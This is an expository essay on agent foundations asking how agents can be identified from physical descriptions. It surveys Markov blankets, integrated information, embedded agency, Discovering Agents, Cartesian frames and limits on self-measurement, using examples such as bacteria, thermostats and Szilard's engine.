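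In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) looked at how often the two conditions hold together. They studied linear systems with weak connections, which are about the simplest systems the theory could apply to. Unless several terms happened to cancel, an exact blanket appeared only in special arrangements, such as loops in which influence travels in one direction. With stronger connections, even those arrangements usually had no exact blanket. The theory also restricts the flows that keep a system out of equilibrium, which rules out nearly all asymmetry between the agent and its environment. Aguilera and colleagues point out that living things depend on such asymmetries, for instance to take in food and expel waste.

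Biehl and colleagues found a related problem in a later version of the theory. Its conditions together imply that the four groups of variables form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal. In a bacterium, the receptors could then affect the rest of the cell only through the flagellar motors, which makes "sensory" an odd name for such variables.

The theory's defenders have conceded some of this. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) discuss an ambiguity that Aguilera and colleagues found in the equations, but they think the critique misinterprets free energy. *On Bayesian mechanics* replies that blankets are common. In a broad class of systems with few connections per variable, the probability of finding an approximate blanket approaches one as the number of variables grows.

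The better reply is to condition on the boundary's whole history instead of its present state. In the three-variable example, once the full history of $b$ is known, $b$ is just a known force acting on two separate systems, so $x$ and $y$ are exactly independent. Beck and Ramstead (2025) define blankets this way in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. Conditioning on history resolves the conflict between the two definitions by making the absence of direct influence sufficient for a blanket. But both replies make blankets easier to find, and a definition of agency needs a property that most physical systems lack.

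### Boundaries that move

A bacterium also moves, and a fixed set of variables can't follow it. Suppose sugar is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a pool, and the bacterium always swims to it. Each end has its own group of variables, which describe its contents at each moment. A blanket around the left end contains no bacterium in half of the histories, and a blanket around both ends contains a lot of water. So no fixed set of variables contains the bacterium, and only the bacterium, in every history. We could avoid this by starting with a variable for "the bacterium, wherever it is", but then we would have identified the agent before looking for its blanket.

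This argument comes from an online discussion of agent foundations, the attempt to describe agents mathematically. Its author later withdrew it because it assumed unnecessarily that each variable in a blanket must correspond to a fixed part of the underlying causal model. The variables can instead be functions of the whole physical state. For example, "the sugar concentration at the cell's surface" refers to different molecules in different histories, and knowing its value doesn't reveal where the cell is.

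The withdrawal seems right, but the extra freedom creates two problems. A variable that refers to different matter in different histories may not behave like an ordinary cause, which makes it harder to tell inputs from outputs. We could also define a variable that records the complete state of the outside. It would be a perfect blanket for anything, because once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the outside. Some further rule has to exclude such variables.

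In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani see three challenges to identifying an agent's boundary: an agent exchanges matter with its surroundings, it moves, and it could have ended up somewhere else. They think Friston's 2013 method can handle the first and third in a world made of particles, because it determines the blanket from the particles interacting at the time. It is less clear what to do in a world of fields, where each point in space always has the same neighbours.

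### An algorithm that relabels the parts

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm lets the boundary move. It starts with measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element at each moment as inside an object, part of its boundary, or outside. An element can't go from inside to outside without first being part of the boundary. The algorithm also looks for a few large-scale variables that summarize what each group is doing, and lets the inside and outside variables affect each other only through those of the boundary.

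These rules alone leave far too many possibilities, since every element at every moment has a blanket of its own. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a preference for simplicity, and choose the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each test system and kept the run with the best score. For three of the systems, they report these labels:

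| System | Inside | Boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | Moving balls | Balls in a collision | Balls almost at rest |
| Newton's cradle, second most common | Moving balls on one side | Balls almost at rest | Moving balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | Flame | Front and back of the burning zone | Burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | Point near one lobe | Point moving between the lobes | Point near the other lobe |

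For Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, an earlier method with a fixed boundary always found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new labels match what people see much better, which is either a single pendulum that passes through the row or two groups of balls that take turns moving. But the same five balls can be divided in both ways, and nothing about the cradle makes one division obviously correct.

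The fuse is a stronger result because critics had used flames as a counterexample to Markov blankets. No part of the fuse burns for long, but the algorithm followed the flame along it. On some runs the algorithm instead labelled the burnt part as the object, but those runs scored worse.

In the Lorenz attractor, a single point circles one of two lobes and switches between them unpredictably. The labels "inside" and "outside" refer to the same point at different times, so they distinguish two kinds of behaviour rather than two things.

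In a simulation of particles that gather into a cell-like shape, Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to eleven objects, and the algorithm found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It labelled the membrane as a different object when the membrane grew structures like flagella. An agent should be able to change its shape without becoming a different agent, so these labels would have to be merged to represent one agent.

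The algorithm starts from a list of elements and a collection of observed histories. Someone also chooses how many objects to allow, how many variables each one gets, and which kind of equations count as simple (linear ones in these tests). Beck and Ramstead describe the resulting labels as useful to someone modelling the system, for prediction and compression, and don't claim that the labels have any metaphysical significance.

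The method classifies objects by how their boundaries behave over time, including how an object's outputs depend on its inputs. Two agents that always respond in the same way would therefore be of the same type. But the method isn't designed to separate agents from other things. A boundary's behavior also includes how the environment responds to the object, and the equations treat both sides alike. In the fuse example, the variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment.

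### How much leakage to allow

Real boundaries are never perfectly tight, and an agent that received no information from its surroundings couldn't respond to them. A practical search therefore has to tolerate some leakage. In the three-variable example, a limit of 0.1 bits would reject the boundary at $c = 2$, where the leak is 0.21 bits, but accept it at $c = 1$, where the leak is 0.03 bits. The physics changes smoothly between these two cases, so whether the system has a boundary depends on the chosen limit.

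One program for unsupervised agent discovery, the search for agents in unlabeled data, first groups variables with high mutual information. It then tests whether each group has a blanket up to the chosen tolerance, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into sensory, active and internal ones. It has been tried on simulated agents that followed simple rules in a shared environment.

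The program quickly merged agents into one when they interacted or shared resources. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sunlight, because their variables were perfectly correlated. It often miscategorized variables that rarely changed. A looser tolerance might keep interacting agents apart, but no tolerance would separate the solar panels, since the data contain no difference between them. Including position among the variables would separate them. The test cases also contained only agents and their environment, so they don't show whether the program would mistake an object such as a rock for an agent.

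### Patterns in place of boundaries

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani take a different approach, which doesn't begin with a boundary. They look for patterns in space and time whose parts make one another more likely. A pattern consists of particular values of particular variables at particular times, such as "these cells are black now, and those cells are black one step later". For any way of splitting a pattern $x$ into parts $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, they calculate

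$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots}$$

The pattern is *integrated* if this number is positive for every possible split.

If a memory bit starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes, the pattern "0 at three successive times" has probability 1/2. Each single 0 also has probability 1/2, so splitting the pattern into three gives $\log_2 (0.5/0.125)$, or 2 bits. Splitting it into a pair and a single 0 gives 1 bit. Both values are positive, so the pattern is integrated. If a new fair coin toss set the bit each time, every split would give zero.

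The calculation applies to one pattern in one history, so the pattern can occupy different variables in another history. A bacterium that swims left and one that swims right can therefore both qualify. Biehl and colleagues expect bacteria to be more integrated in space than rocks, because half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one, while half a rock is still a rock and therefore common.

They tested part of the idea in the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change according to fixed rules. The grid had only 16 cells, and they calculated scores only for the split into single cells, which is a weaker test than checking every split. A blank grid scored 4.9 over three time steps, while the highest-scoring grid scored 85.4. For a moving pattern, they tried every way of selecting 14 cells at each of the three steps. The scores ranged from 32.5 to 54.4, and the best selection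 changed from step to step as the pattern moved. When they shifted the starting position down by one cell, the best selection scored only 39.8, but it scored 54.4 again when they shifted it down by one cell too.

The measure can therefore follow something that moves. Biehl and colleagues describe their results as inconclusive about structures relevant to real agents, and the grid was too small to show such structures. A further problem with the weaker test is that a blank grid passes it.

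The method needs a list of elementary variables arranged in space and time, and a probability distribution over starting states. The choice of distribution can determine whether a pattern is integrated, even when the history that actually happened stays the same. If the memory bit were 0 in every possible history, each probability would be 1, the result would be zero, and the pattern would no longer be integrated.

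Biehl and colleagues want their definition of integrated patterns to cover rocks and crystals as well as organisms, and don't expect every such pattern to be an agent. They plan to look for agents among these patterns by their perception, action and goals. Biehl's thesis takes the next step by defining actions and perceptions for any set of entities. This order seems sensible because it separates the question of what persists from that of what acts.

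### Individuals that predict themselves

Krakauer and colleagues, in work on the "information theory of individuality", suggest that an individual is something that carries information about itself into the future. Baltieri (2023), in *First-principles definitions of agents*, summarizes their approach. It starts with the information that a system $X$ and its environment $Y$ together provide about the system's next state, which one can divide in two ways:

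$$I(X_t,Y_t;X_{t+1}) = I(X_t;X_{t+1}) + I(Y_t;X_{t+1}\,|\,X_t)$$

$$I(X_t,Y_t;X_{t+1}) = I(Y_t;X_{t+1}) + I(X_t;X_{t+1}\,|\,Y_t)$$

The first version counts everything the system's present state predicts as the system's contribution, then adds what the environment contributes beyond that. The second version counts the environment's contribution first.

The two divisions give opposite results for the demon's memory in Szilard's engine. Suppose the memory has just recorded which side of the box the molecule is on, and neither then changes. The memory's next state contains one bit. By the first division, that bit comes entirely from the memory, so the memory looks like a self-contained individual. By the second, it comes entirely from the molecule. Both calculations are correct, so whether the memory counts as an individual depends on which division we choose.

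The approach makes no assumptions about the underlying physics and can find individuals at several levels, such as a cell, an animal and a colony. Biehl and colleagues describe an algorithm from Krakauer and colleagues that classifies each variable at each moment as inside or outside the individual. It can follow a moving organism when there is one expected course of events. But because it averages over all possible histories, it gives the same division in each, so it can't follow a bacterium that might swim either way. Baltieri finds no clear rule for generating the divisions to compare, and notes that the theory doesn't include action. A rock's present state predicts its future state extremely well, so the measure seems better suited to finding persistent things than agents.

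### Keeping only the most integrated set

Most of these methods find too many candidates. *Integrated information theory*, which began as a theory of consciousness, has a rule for choosing among them. The rule is to calculate how far the causes and effects of the whole go beyond those of its parts, for every candidate set of elements and at every scale, and to select only the set with the highest value. Researchers have since applied the theory to agency.

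The rule avoids endless blankets within blankets. Its drawback is that if a whole animal has the highest value, none of its cells is an agent, not even an immune cell actively chasing a bacterium.

The maximum also doesn't have to be unique. In a ring of six identical elements, all in the same state and each connected in the same way to its two neighbours, rotating the ring changes nothing. So if a stretch of three neighbouring elements has the highest value, every other stretch of three has the same value. These stretches overlap, so the rule cannot count them all as separate systems, and there is no physical reason to prefer one. We could break the tie by convention, but then the dynamics alone would not determine the boundary. Exact ties may be rare in nature, but near-ties should be more common, and in those cases a tiny change in one connection could move the boundary to a different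 set of elements.

Integrated information theory is based on what would happen if we put the elements into various states, so it relies less than the other methods on how often each state occurs. But the elements must still be specified first. Baltieri observes that the choice of variables in causal models of this kind is somewhat subjective, and doubts whether the methods are independent of an observer. The theory also doesn't require a system to pursue anything, so a highly integrated system that did nothing useful would count.

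### Choosing the boundary and the encoding together

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes to find agents by jointly optimizing a boundary and an internal encoding. The boundary specifies the variables through which a system and its environment affect each other, and the encoding specifies which differences among the system's internal states count. In a thermostat, the boundary might consist of the temperature at the metal strip and the current to the heater, and the encoding might distinguish only the two positions of the switch.

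The system must be connected, so that its parts don't evolve independently. Its surroundings may affect it only through the boundary, and the encoding must preserve the distinctions the system needs for its task. The best remaining option avoids processing useless information. An encoding that also tracked the vibrations of every atom in the thermostat, for example, would have more information to erase without improving control of the room's temperature.

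Fagan's main measure is a ratio that he calls intelligence:

$$\chi = \frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

$W_{\text{causal}}$ is the useful work the system causes in its environment, compared with what would have happened with a passive boundary. $I_{\text{irr}}$ is the information it irreversibly processes. A second ratio divides the same kind of work by the information the system preserves. Fagan calls this ratio "consciousness", but only as a name for the measure. The best description of an agent is supposed to maximize both ratios.

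The connection requirement stops two unconnected bacteria from counting as a single system, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert's thermodynamic multiplier could not do. But two ratios can peak at different boundaries, and then someone has to decide how to weigh them against each other. A large ratio may also reflect a sensitive environment more than a capable agent. A pebble that sets off an avalanche causes a lot of work while processing very little information, so it would seem to score highly unless the definition of useful work excludes avalanches.

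That definition comes from outside the system. Fagan measures work "aligned with externally specified goals" and calls the identification of the system "a fundamental modelling decision". Of these methods, only this one builds goals into the search for a boundary, so it has the best chance of finding agents and not just persistent things. But different goals can lead to different boundaries. The heat that a refrigerator releases into the kitchen is waste if the goal is to keep milk cold but useful output if the goal is to warm the kitchen, and the complete record of the kitchen doesn't contain either goal.

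## What goes wrong when the agent is part of the world being described?

Economists and computer scientists usually avoid the problem of finding an agent's boundary by assuming one. In their standard model, the agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends observations back. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this model with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game.

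Emmy, their other character, lives in the world she is trying to change. Her brain is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and her decisions are events in that world. Demski and Garrabrant call her an *embedded agent*. Any agents in the sealed box would be like Emmy, but most of the theory of rational choice is about agents like Alexei.

### What the standard model takes for granted

The most fully worked-out version of the standard model is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner. It always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over every environment that a computer program could produce. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simple environments count for more. A program is consistent with a series of actions $a$, observations $o$ and rewards $r$ if

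$$U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$$

where $U$ is the computer that runs the program. The formula treats the environment as a function that takes actions as input and returns observations and rewards. Someone has therefore already decided which events in the world are the actions and which are the observations.

AIXI is uncomputable, but it considers only computable environments, so it couldn't exist inside any of them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) formalize the ways AIXI is commonly said to fail as a model of an embedded agent, and set out to prove that these failures occur. They focus on a variant that treats its own actions as part of the history it predicts.

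Several of Emmy's difficulties also arise in defining agency. One is that nothing in the physics marks an agent's inputs and outputs. When a sugar molecule reaches a bacterium, the observation could begin when the molecule touches the cell, when it binds to a receptor, or when the receptor changes shape. The problem is worse when an agent has copies. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will do the same thing. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy could then think of herself as controlling one robot or both, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself.

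Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and the true description isn't among the hypotheses she can consider. If an agent had to choose the best action in light of every possible hypothesis, no physical system would be an agent. A definition must therefore allow approximations and specify how rough they can be.

Finally, Emmy has parts that can change. AIXI follows the same rule forever, but a bacterium's way of responding to sugar depends on its molecules, which a mutation or a drug can alter. We would need to know which of these changes the agent survives, and to distinguish changes it makes in response to its situation from damage.

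### Actions that never happen

An agent chooses by comparing what would happen under each action it could take. But an embedded agent takes only one of these actions, and in a deterministic world the earlier microstate determines which one.

Demski and Garrabrant show how this causes trouble with a simple choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Suppose the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five. The probability of getting some amount $B$ if it takes the ten is then

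$$P(B\,|\,\text{ten}) = \frac{P(B \text{ and ten})}{P(\text{ten})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

so it has no expected value for the ten to compare with the five.

An agent that uses logic instead of probability can reach an even stranger result. Suppose the agent is a program with access to its own code. It searches for a proof that taking the five leads to more money than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If there were a proof of $P$, the agent would find it and take the five, which would make the first half of $P$ true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that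 can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. So with enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The reasoning is valid. The mistake was to treat "what would happen if I took the ten" as an ordinary logical conditional. If we read the sealed box's file the same way, every statement about what would have followed from an action nobody took would be true, and none would tell us anything about agency.

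Definitions based on interventions avoid this problem by setting the action from outside. The do-divergence theorem, for example, compares a controller with a blind version of itself. But the calculation requires the probability of each outcome for every combination of action and observation. A perfect thermostat never leaves the heater off on a cold evening, so the probabilities for that combination are again 0/0. We know from how rooms and heaters work that the room would stay at 15 °C, but no record of the thermostat's behaviour would show it.

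The file does include the laws of motion, which can fill this gap. We can take the microstate on a cold evening, change the heater's switch to "off", leave everything else as it was, and calculate what happens next. This doesn't require a person inside the box. But "leave everything else as it was" has a definite meaning only if we know which other variables there are.

The two-bit version of Szilard's engine makes this concrete. The molecule's side $g$ and the memory $m$ are both 1, so the variable $u$, which records whether they differ, is 0. Feedback will replace $g$ with $g \oplus m$. We want to know what would have happened if the memory had been 0:

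- If we change $m$ and hold $g$ fixed, the molecule is still at 1 before the feedback and stays there, because $1 \oplus 0 = 1$.
- If we change $m$ and hold $u$ fixed, the molecule must be at 0 too, so that the bits still match. It stays there, because $0 \oplus 0 = 0$.

The same question about the same memory has two answers, and the law for the two bits gives no reason to prefer either. So an intervention depends on a partition, but not on anyone's knowledge.

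Locality is a reason to hold $g$ fixed, but only after we have decided which region is the memory. Also, a switch can be off in an enormous number of microstates, so the calculation needs a rule for choosing one, or a probability distribution over them.

We could instead look for an earlier state from which the heater would have stayed off without any outside change. For a thermostat, the obvious choice is a state that leads to a warmer evening. But then the action and the circumstances change together, so we can't tell what the action contributed.

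### A test for adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A company would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

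Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It goes where it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

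and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Changing the ice or the cheese can reverse this:

| Chance of going where it chose | Chance that cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses left | Success if it chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Three ordinary variables describe one round: the mouse's choice, its position afterwards, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each with a *mechanism variable*, which describes the rule that produces it. The mechanism for the position is $p$, the mechanism for getting the cheese is $q$, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

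The test is to change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and see whether the decision rule changes. If we move most of the cheese to the left and the mouse finds out, it should start choosing left. It should also start choosing left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

Two further experiments identify the mouse's goal. If it got cheese equally often wherever it ended up, it would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a way to get cheese. And if its choice no longer affected its position, it would stop adjusting to where the cheese is. The second experiment excludes changes that happen for other reasons. A door hinge that rusts in a damp climate also responds differently to a push, but it would have rusted even if the door's position had no further effects.

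Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on such experiments labels every decision and goal correctly, given five assumptions, one of which is that every agent always responds to a change in the best possible way. No embedded agent can do this in general, so the theorem describes an ideal case. The definition requires only that the agent adapts.

The thermostat fails the test because, if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

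The bacterium seems to get the same result. If we changed its motors so that its usual movements took it away from sugar, it would probably keep making them until it starved. Its descendants might evolve a new response over many generations, but then the agent would be the bacterium together with its evolution. One of the paper's authors accepts this kind of conclusion in the comments on Kenton's online summary of *Discovering Agents*. In this view, a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, whereas a human can adapt without evolving again. The author suggests reserving "proper agents" for systems like humans and doubts that an ant would qualify.

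This distinction is useful, but it means the clearest example of an agent in the sealed box isn't an agent by itself. It also creates a new boundary problem, because someone has to decide how much of a system's history to include, and the file doesn't mark where the process that created the thermostat began.

### Choosing the variables for the test

Most objections to *Discovering Agents* concern what the experimenter must know beforehand. In a comment on the online summary, Ryan Carey argues that the definition works well once someone has separated the mechanisms from the ordinary variables, but that a physical system doesn't come with this separation. Carey asks, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a similar objection. It gives a causal model with the same structure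 as the mouse example but without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds no agent in it. To avoid this problem, the paper defines goal-directedness in causal networks without mechanism variables.

The same author replies to Carey that repetition can supply the separation. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. A change to the ice that lasts for all the rounds is a change of mechanism, because the mouse has time to adapt to it, whereas a change in a single round affects an ordinary variable. The distinction then depends on how fast the mouse learns compared with how long the change lasts, which is a physical fact. However, we have to know what counts as another round of the same game, and no two moments in the box are exactly alike.

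Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the model includes. In the full model, the mouse's position is neither a decision nor a goal. If we leave out the cheese, the algorithm labels the position as the mouse's goal. If we instead leave out the mouse's choice, the algorithm labels the position as the decision. The mouse behaves the same way in all three cases. In their view, a choice of variables is a frame for modelling the system, and what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to that frame.

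The number of agents can change too. In one of their examples, a learning program has an actor that picks actions and a critic that predicts how well they will turn out. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, a coarser model contains only one, and both are accurate. The algorithm also merges a human and a robot into one agent if they have the same goal, which Kenton and colleagues count as an error. In the online discussion, one of the authors expects that coarse-graining usually won't change whether a system contains any agents, but has no results to support this.

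The experimenter first needs a procedure for measuring and setting every variable, including the mechanisms. We can therefore use the definition to find agents among variables we already know how to change. This improves on assuming who the agents are, but we cannot apply the definition directly to a list of particles.

### Cartesian frames

A more radical response is to treat the boundary as variable. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes an agent by its options. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair of option and state. We can write the frame as a matrix with options as rows, states as columns, and worlds as entries.

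Take the thermostat again. The room starts at 15 °C or 20 °C, and the heater can add five degrees. Each world below consists of the starting and final temperatures:

| | Cold evening | Mild evening |
|---|---|---|
| On | 15 → 20 | 20 → 25 |
| Off | 15 → 15 | 20 → 20 |
| On only if cold | 15 → 20 | 20 → 20 |
| On only if mild | 15 → 15 | 20 → 25 |

A controller with only the first two options can't guarantee that the room ends at 20 °C. The third option guarantees it and the fourth rules it out, so a controller with all four options controls whether the room ends at 20 °C.

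The matrix shows the effect of having a sensor, though it doesn't contain one. In the full theory, an agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing the first if the fact is true and the second if it is false. The four-row controller can observe whether the evening is cold, but the two-row controller can't. Inputs and outputs therefore follow from the set of options, and nobody has to specify them at the start.

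The theory also has precise rules for comparing frames. A *morphism* from one frame to another translates the first agent's options into the second's, and the second environment's states back into the first's, so that the resulting worlds always agree. There is a morphism from the two-row frame to the four-row frame, since "on" and "off" lead to the same worlds in both. The larger controller can therefore do whatever the smaller one can. Morphisms are a partial equivalent of the translation rules in relativity.

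They are only partial because many frames have no morphism between them. We can arrange the four worlds in the first two rows in a two-by-two matrix in six ways, ignoring the order of the rows and columns. Three of these are the other three with rows and columns exchanged, which makes the weather the agent and the heater its environment. The theory treats both sides alike, so it doesn't determine which one is really the agent.

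The remaining three correspond to the three ways of describing Szilard's two bits. One of them keeps "on" and "off" as the rows but uses "ends at 20 °C" and "doesn't end at 20 °C" as the columns:

| | Ends at 20 °C | Doesn't end at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| On | 15 → 20 | 20 → 25 |
| Off | 20 → 20 | 15 → 15 |

In this frame, the environment determines whether the room will end at 20 °C, and the heater's setting then determines how warm the room was before anyone switched it on. This is as much a Cartesian frame as the first one, though it seems absurd, because a frame has no built-in order of events. Neither frame has a morphism to the other.

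*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant's follow-up to this work, represents an agent as a partition of the possible worlds, with one part for each of its options. The agent can treat a fact as given if its choice doesn't affect whether the fact holds and, when the fact is false, doesn't affect anything the agent cares about. For a thermostat's cold-evening rule, the fact that the evening is cold meets both conditions, because the rule doesn't affect the weather and makes no difference on mild evenings. But this definition starts with a set of possibilities that someone has already factored into independent parts.

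Which choices an agent has also depends on the model's level of detail. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Amy, who chooses between a sandwich and spaghetti for lunch, in a model that doesn't record the colour of her socks. Options that lead to the same worlds in every environment count as one option, so picking red or yellow socks isn't a choice in this model.

The biggest obstacle to applying a Cartesian frame to the sealed box is that the frame assumes the freedom to choose. The file contains one history, so the only frame we can build from it has one row and one column, and its agent has no alternatives. To get more rows, we need a set of possible histories and a way of dividing responsibility for them between two sides. Cartesian frames let us state this division exactly and compare it with others, but they don't determine which one to use.

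### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel treat the agent as a program instead of a region of space. They start from the fact that no observer has a special place in physics. An agent like AIXI would therefore have to learn both the laws of physics and "bridge rules" that specify, for example, which physical variables correspond to the pixels of its camera. These rules can be long, and AIXI gives less weight to long descriptions.

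In their theory, called *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a hypothesis describes the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs together. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output would require a different physical state. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 3 or 7. If a display would show whichever number the program outputs, the universe runs the program. The universe doesn't run the program if no physical fact depends on the output.

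This doesn't work with ordinary probabilities, because almost every program then counts as running. For example, we know that 2 + 2 is 4, so there is no other output to compare it with. The hypotheses must leave some outputs open without giving them probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. An agent that is uncertain in this way about its own program can also consider actions it won't take.

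The agent finds its place in the world by asking on which inputs the universe runs the agent's code. This changes the puzzle about copies, because if two robots run Emmy's program, the program runs in both and there is no need to choose which one is Emmy.

Kosoy thinks the strongest objection to the theory is that it requires an agent's preferences to satisfy a *monotonicity principle*, under which it is never better for the universe to run fewer programs. The destruction of the universe is then always the worst possible outcome, and adding another, separate world can never make things worse. People can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, so it is unclear how the theory could describe people as agents. Kosoy has possible solutions but thinks each requires accepting something philosophically strange.

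The theory also doesn't define agency, because it assumes an agent whose code is already known. It lets that agent work out where it is, but the sealed box's file doesn't list any agents' code. We could use the theory to find which programs the particles are running, but thermostats and pocket calculators run programs too, so we would still need another criterion for which programs are agents.

### What an observer inside the box can't find out

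Anyone trying to identify the agents from inside the box would face limits that apply to all embedded observers. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the dynamics are deterministic.

*Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* restates the core of the argument. A measurement maps each state of a system to a state of the observer. If two states of the whole system leave an observer inside it in the same state, that observer can't tell them apart. For example, if the observer has a thousand possible states and the rest of the system has a million, there are a billion joint states to distinguish but only a thousand possible results.

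*Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (Breuer 1996) applies this to a measuring apparatus. In quantum theory, the apparatus and the object it measures can be in a joint superposition, in which different results can interfere. The apparatus can't distinguish this from an ordinary statistical mixture of results, and it may systematically mistake one for the other. But this is a mistake only if there is a fact about which state the joint system is in.

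David Wolpert, who worked with Kolchinsky on semantic information, reached a more general result in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). The paper defines an *inference device* by two functions of the universe's entire history. One gives the device's setup, such as its programming, and the other gives its conclusion, which is yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "does the quantity have this value?". The definition covers prediction, observation and memory because it places no condition on the order of events.

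Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it can't infer. One such question is "is this device's conclusion no?", because whichever answer the device concludes, the correct answer is the opposite.

The question can also be about the rest of the universe. Suppose a device turns on a light to answer yes and leaves it off to answer no, and we ask whether the universe will be in a state tomorrow that could only follow from the light being off. In a deterministic world, tomorrow's state determines whether the light was on, so the device gets this wrong too. More computing power or time wouldn't help, and neither would programming the correct answer into the device, because giving that answer makes it wrong.

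Pairs of devices also have limits. Wolpert says one device "strongly infers" another if, roughly, it can make the other adopt any setup and correctly infer what the other then concludes. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), no two devices can strongly infer each other.

An inference device isn't necessarily an agent. Any two functions of the universe's history can serve as its setup and conclusion, as long as the conclusion is yes in some histories and no in others. The rock therefore counts as a device if we take its position as the setup and whether its top is wet as the conclusion. Wolpert often includes a scientist who interprets the device's output, but he also gives a version of the observation example in which hardware does everything, so the limits don't depend on a mind being involved.

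These theorems are compatible with there being an observer-free fact about which parts of the world are agents. Breuer's theorem implies that an insider can't distinguish every state of the box, but the box can still have a definite state. Wolpert's proof even relies on there being a correct answer that the device fails to give. The theorems do mean that nobody inside the box could compile the complete file and verify it.

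However, an insider may not need the complete file to identify the agents, since two microstates that differ only in the position of one air molecule presumably contain the same agents. Wolpert also proves that for any given quantity, some possible device can infer it. The theorems therefore do not rule out that an embedded biologist could identify the bacterium correctly.

Problems would arise mainly when the question is about the observer itself. Suppose a machine reports whether it is an agent, and its builder has arranged for it to start pursuing a goal if it reports no and to shut down permanently if it reports yes. If whether it counts as an agent depends on what it does after reporting, every report it makes will be false. Anyone who watched the machine afterwards could tell whether it was an agent.

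## Is agency a feature of the description rather than of the system?

Every definition so far has needed someone to choose a partition, a set of variables or a standard of success. One could keep looking for a definition that doesn't need these choices, or accept that calling something an agent always involves them, so that agency belongs at least partly to the description. Dennett holds the best-known view of this second kind.

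### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's material. In the design stance, we assume it works as its designer intended, which is how we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever best satisfies those desires. Someone playing chess against a computer can expect it to protect its queen without knowing anything about its circuits or code.

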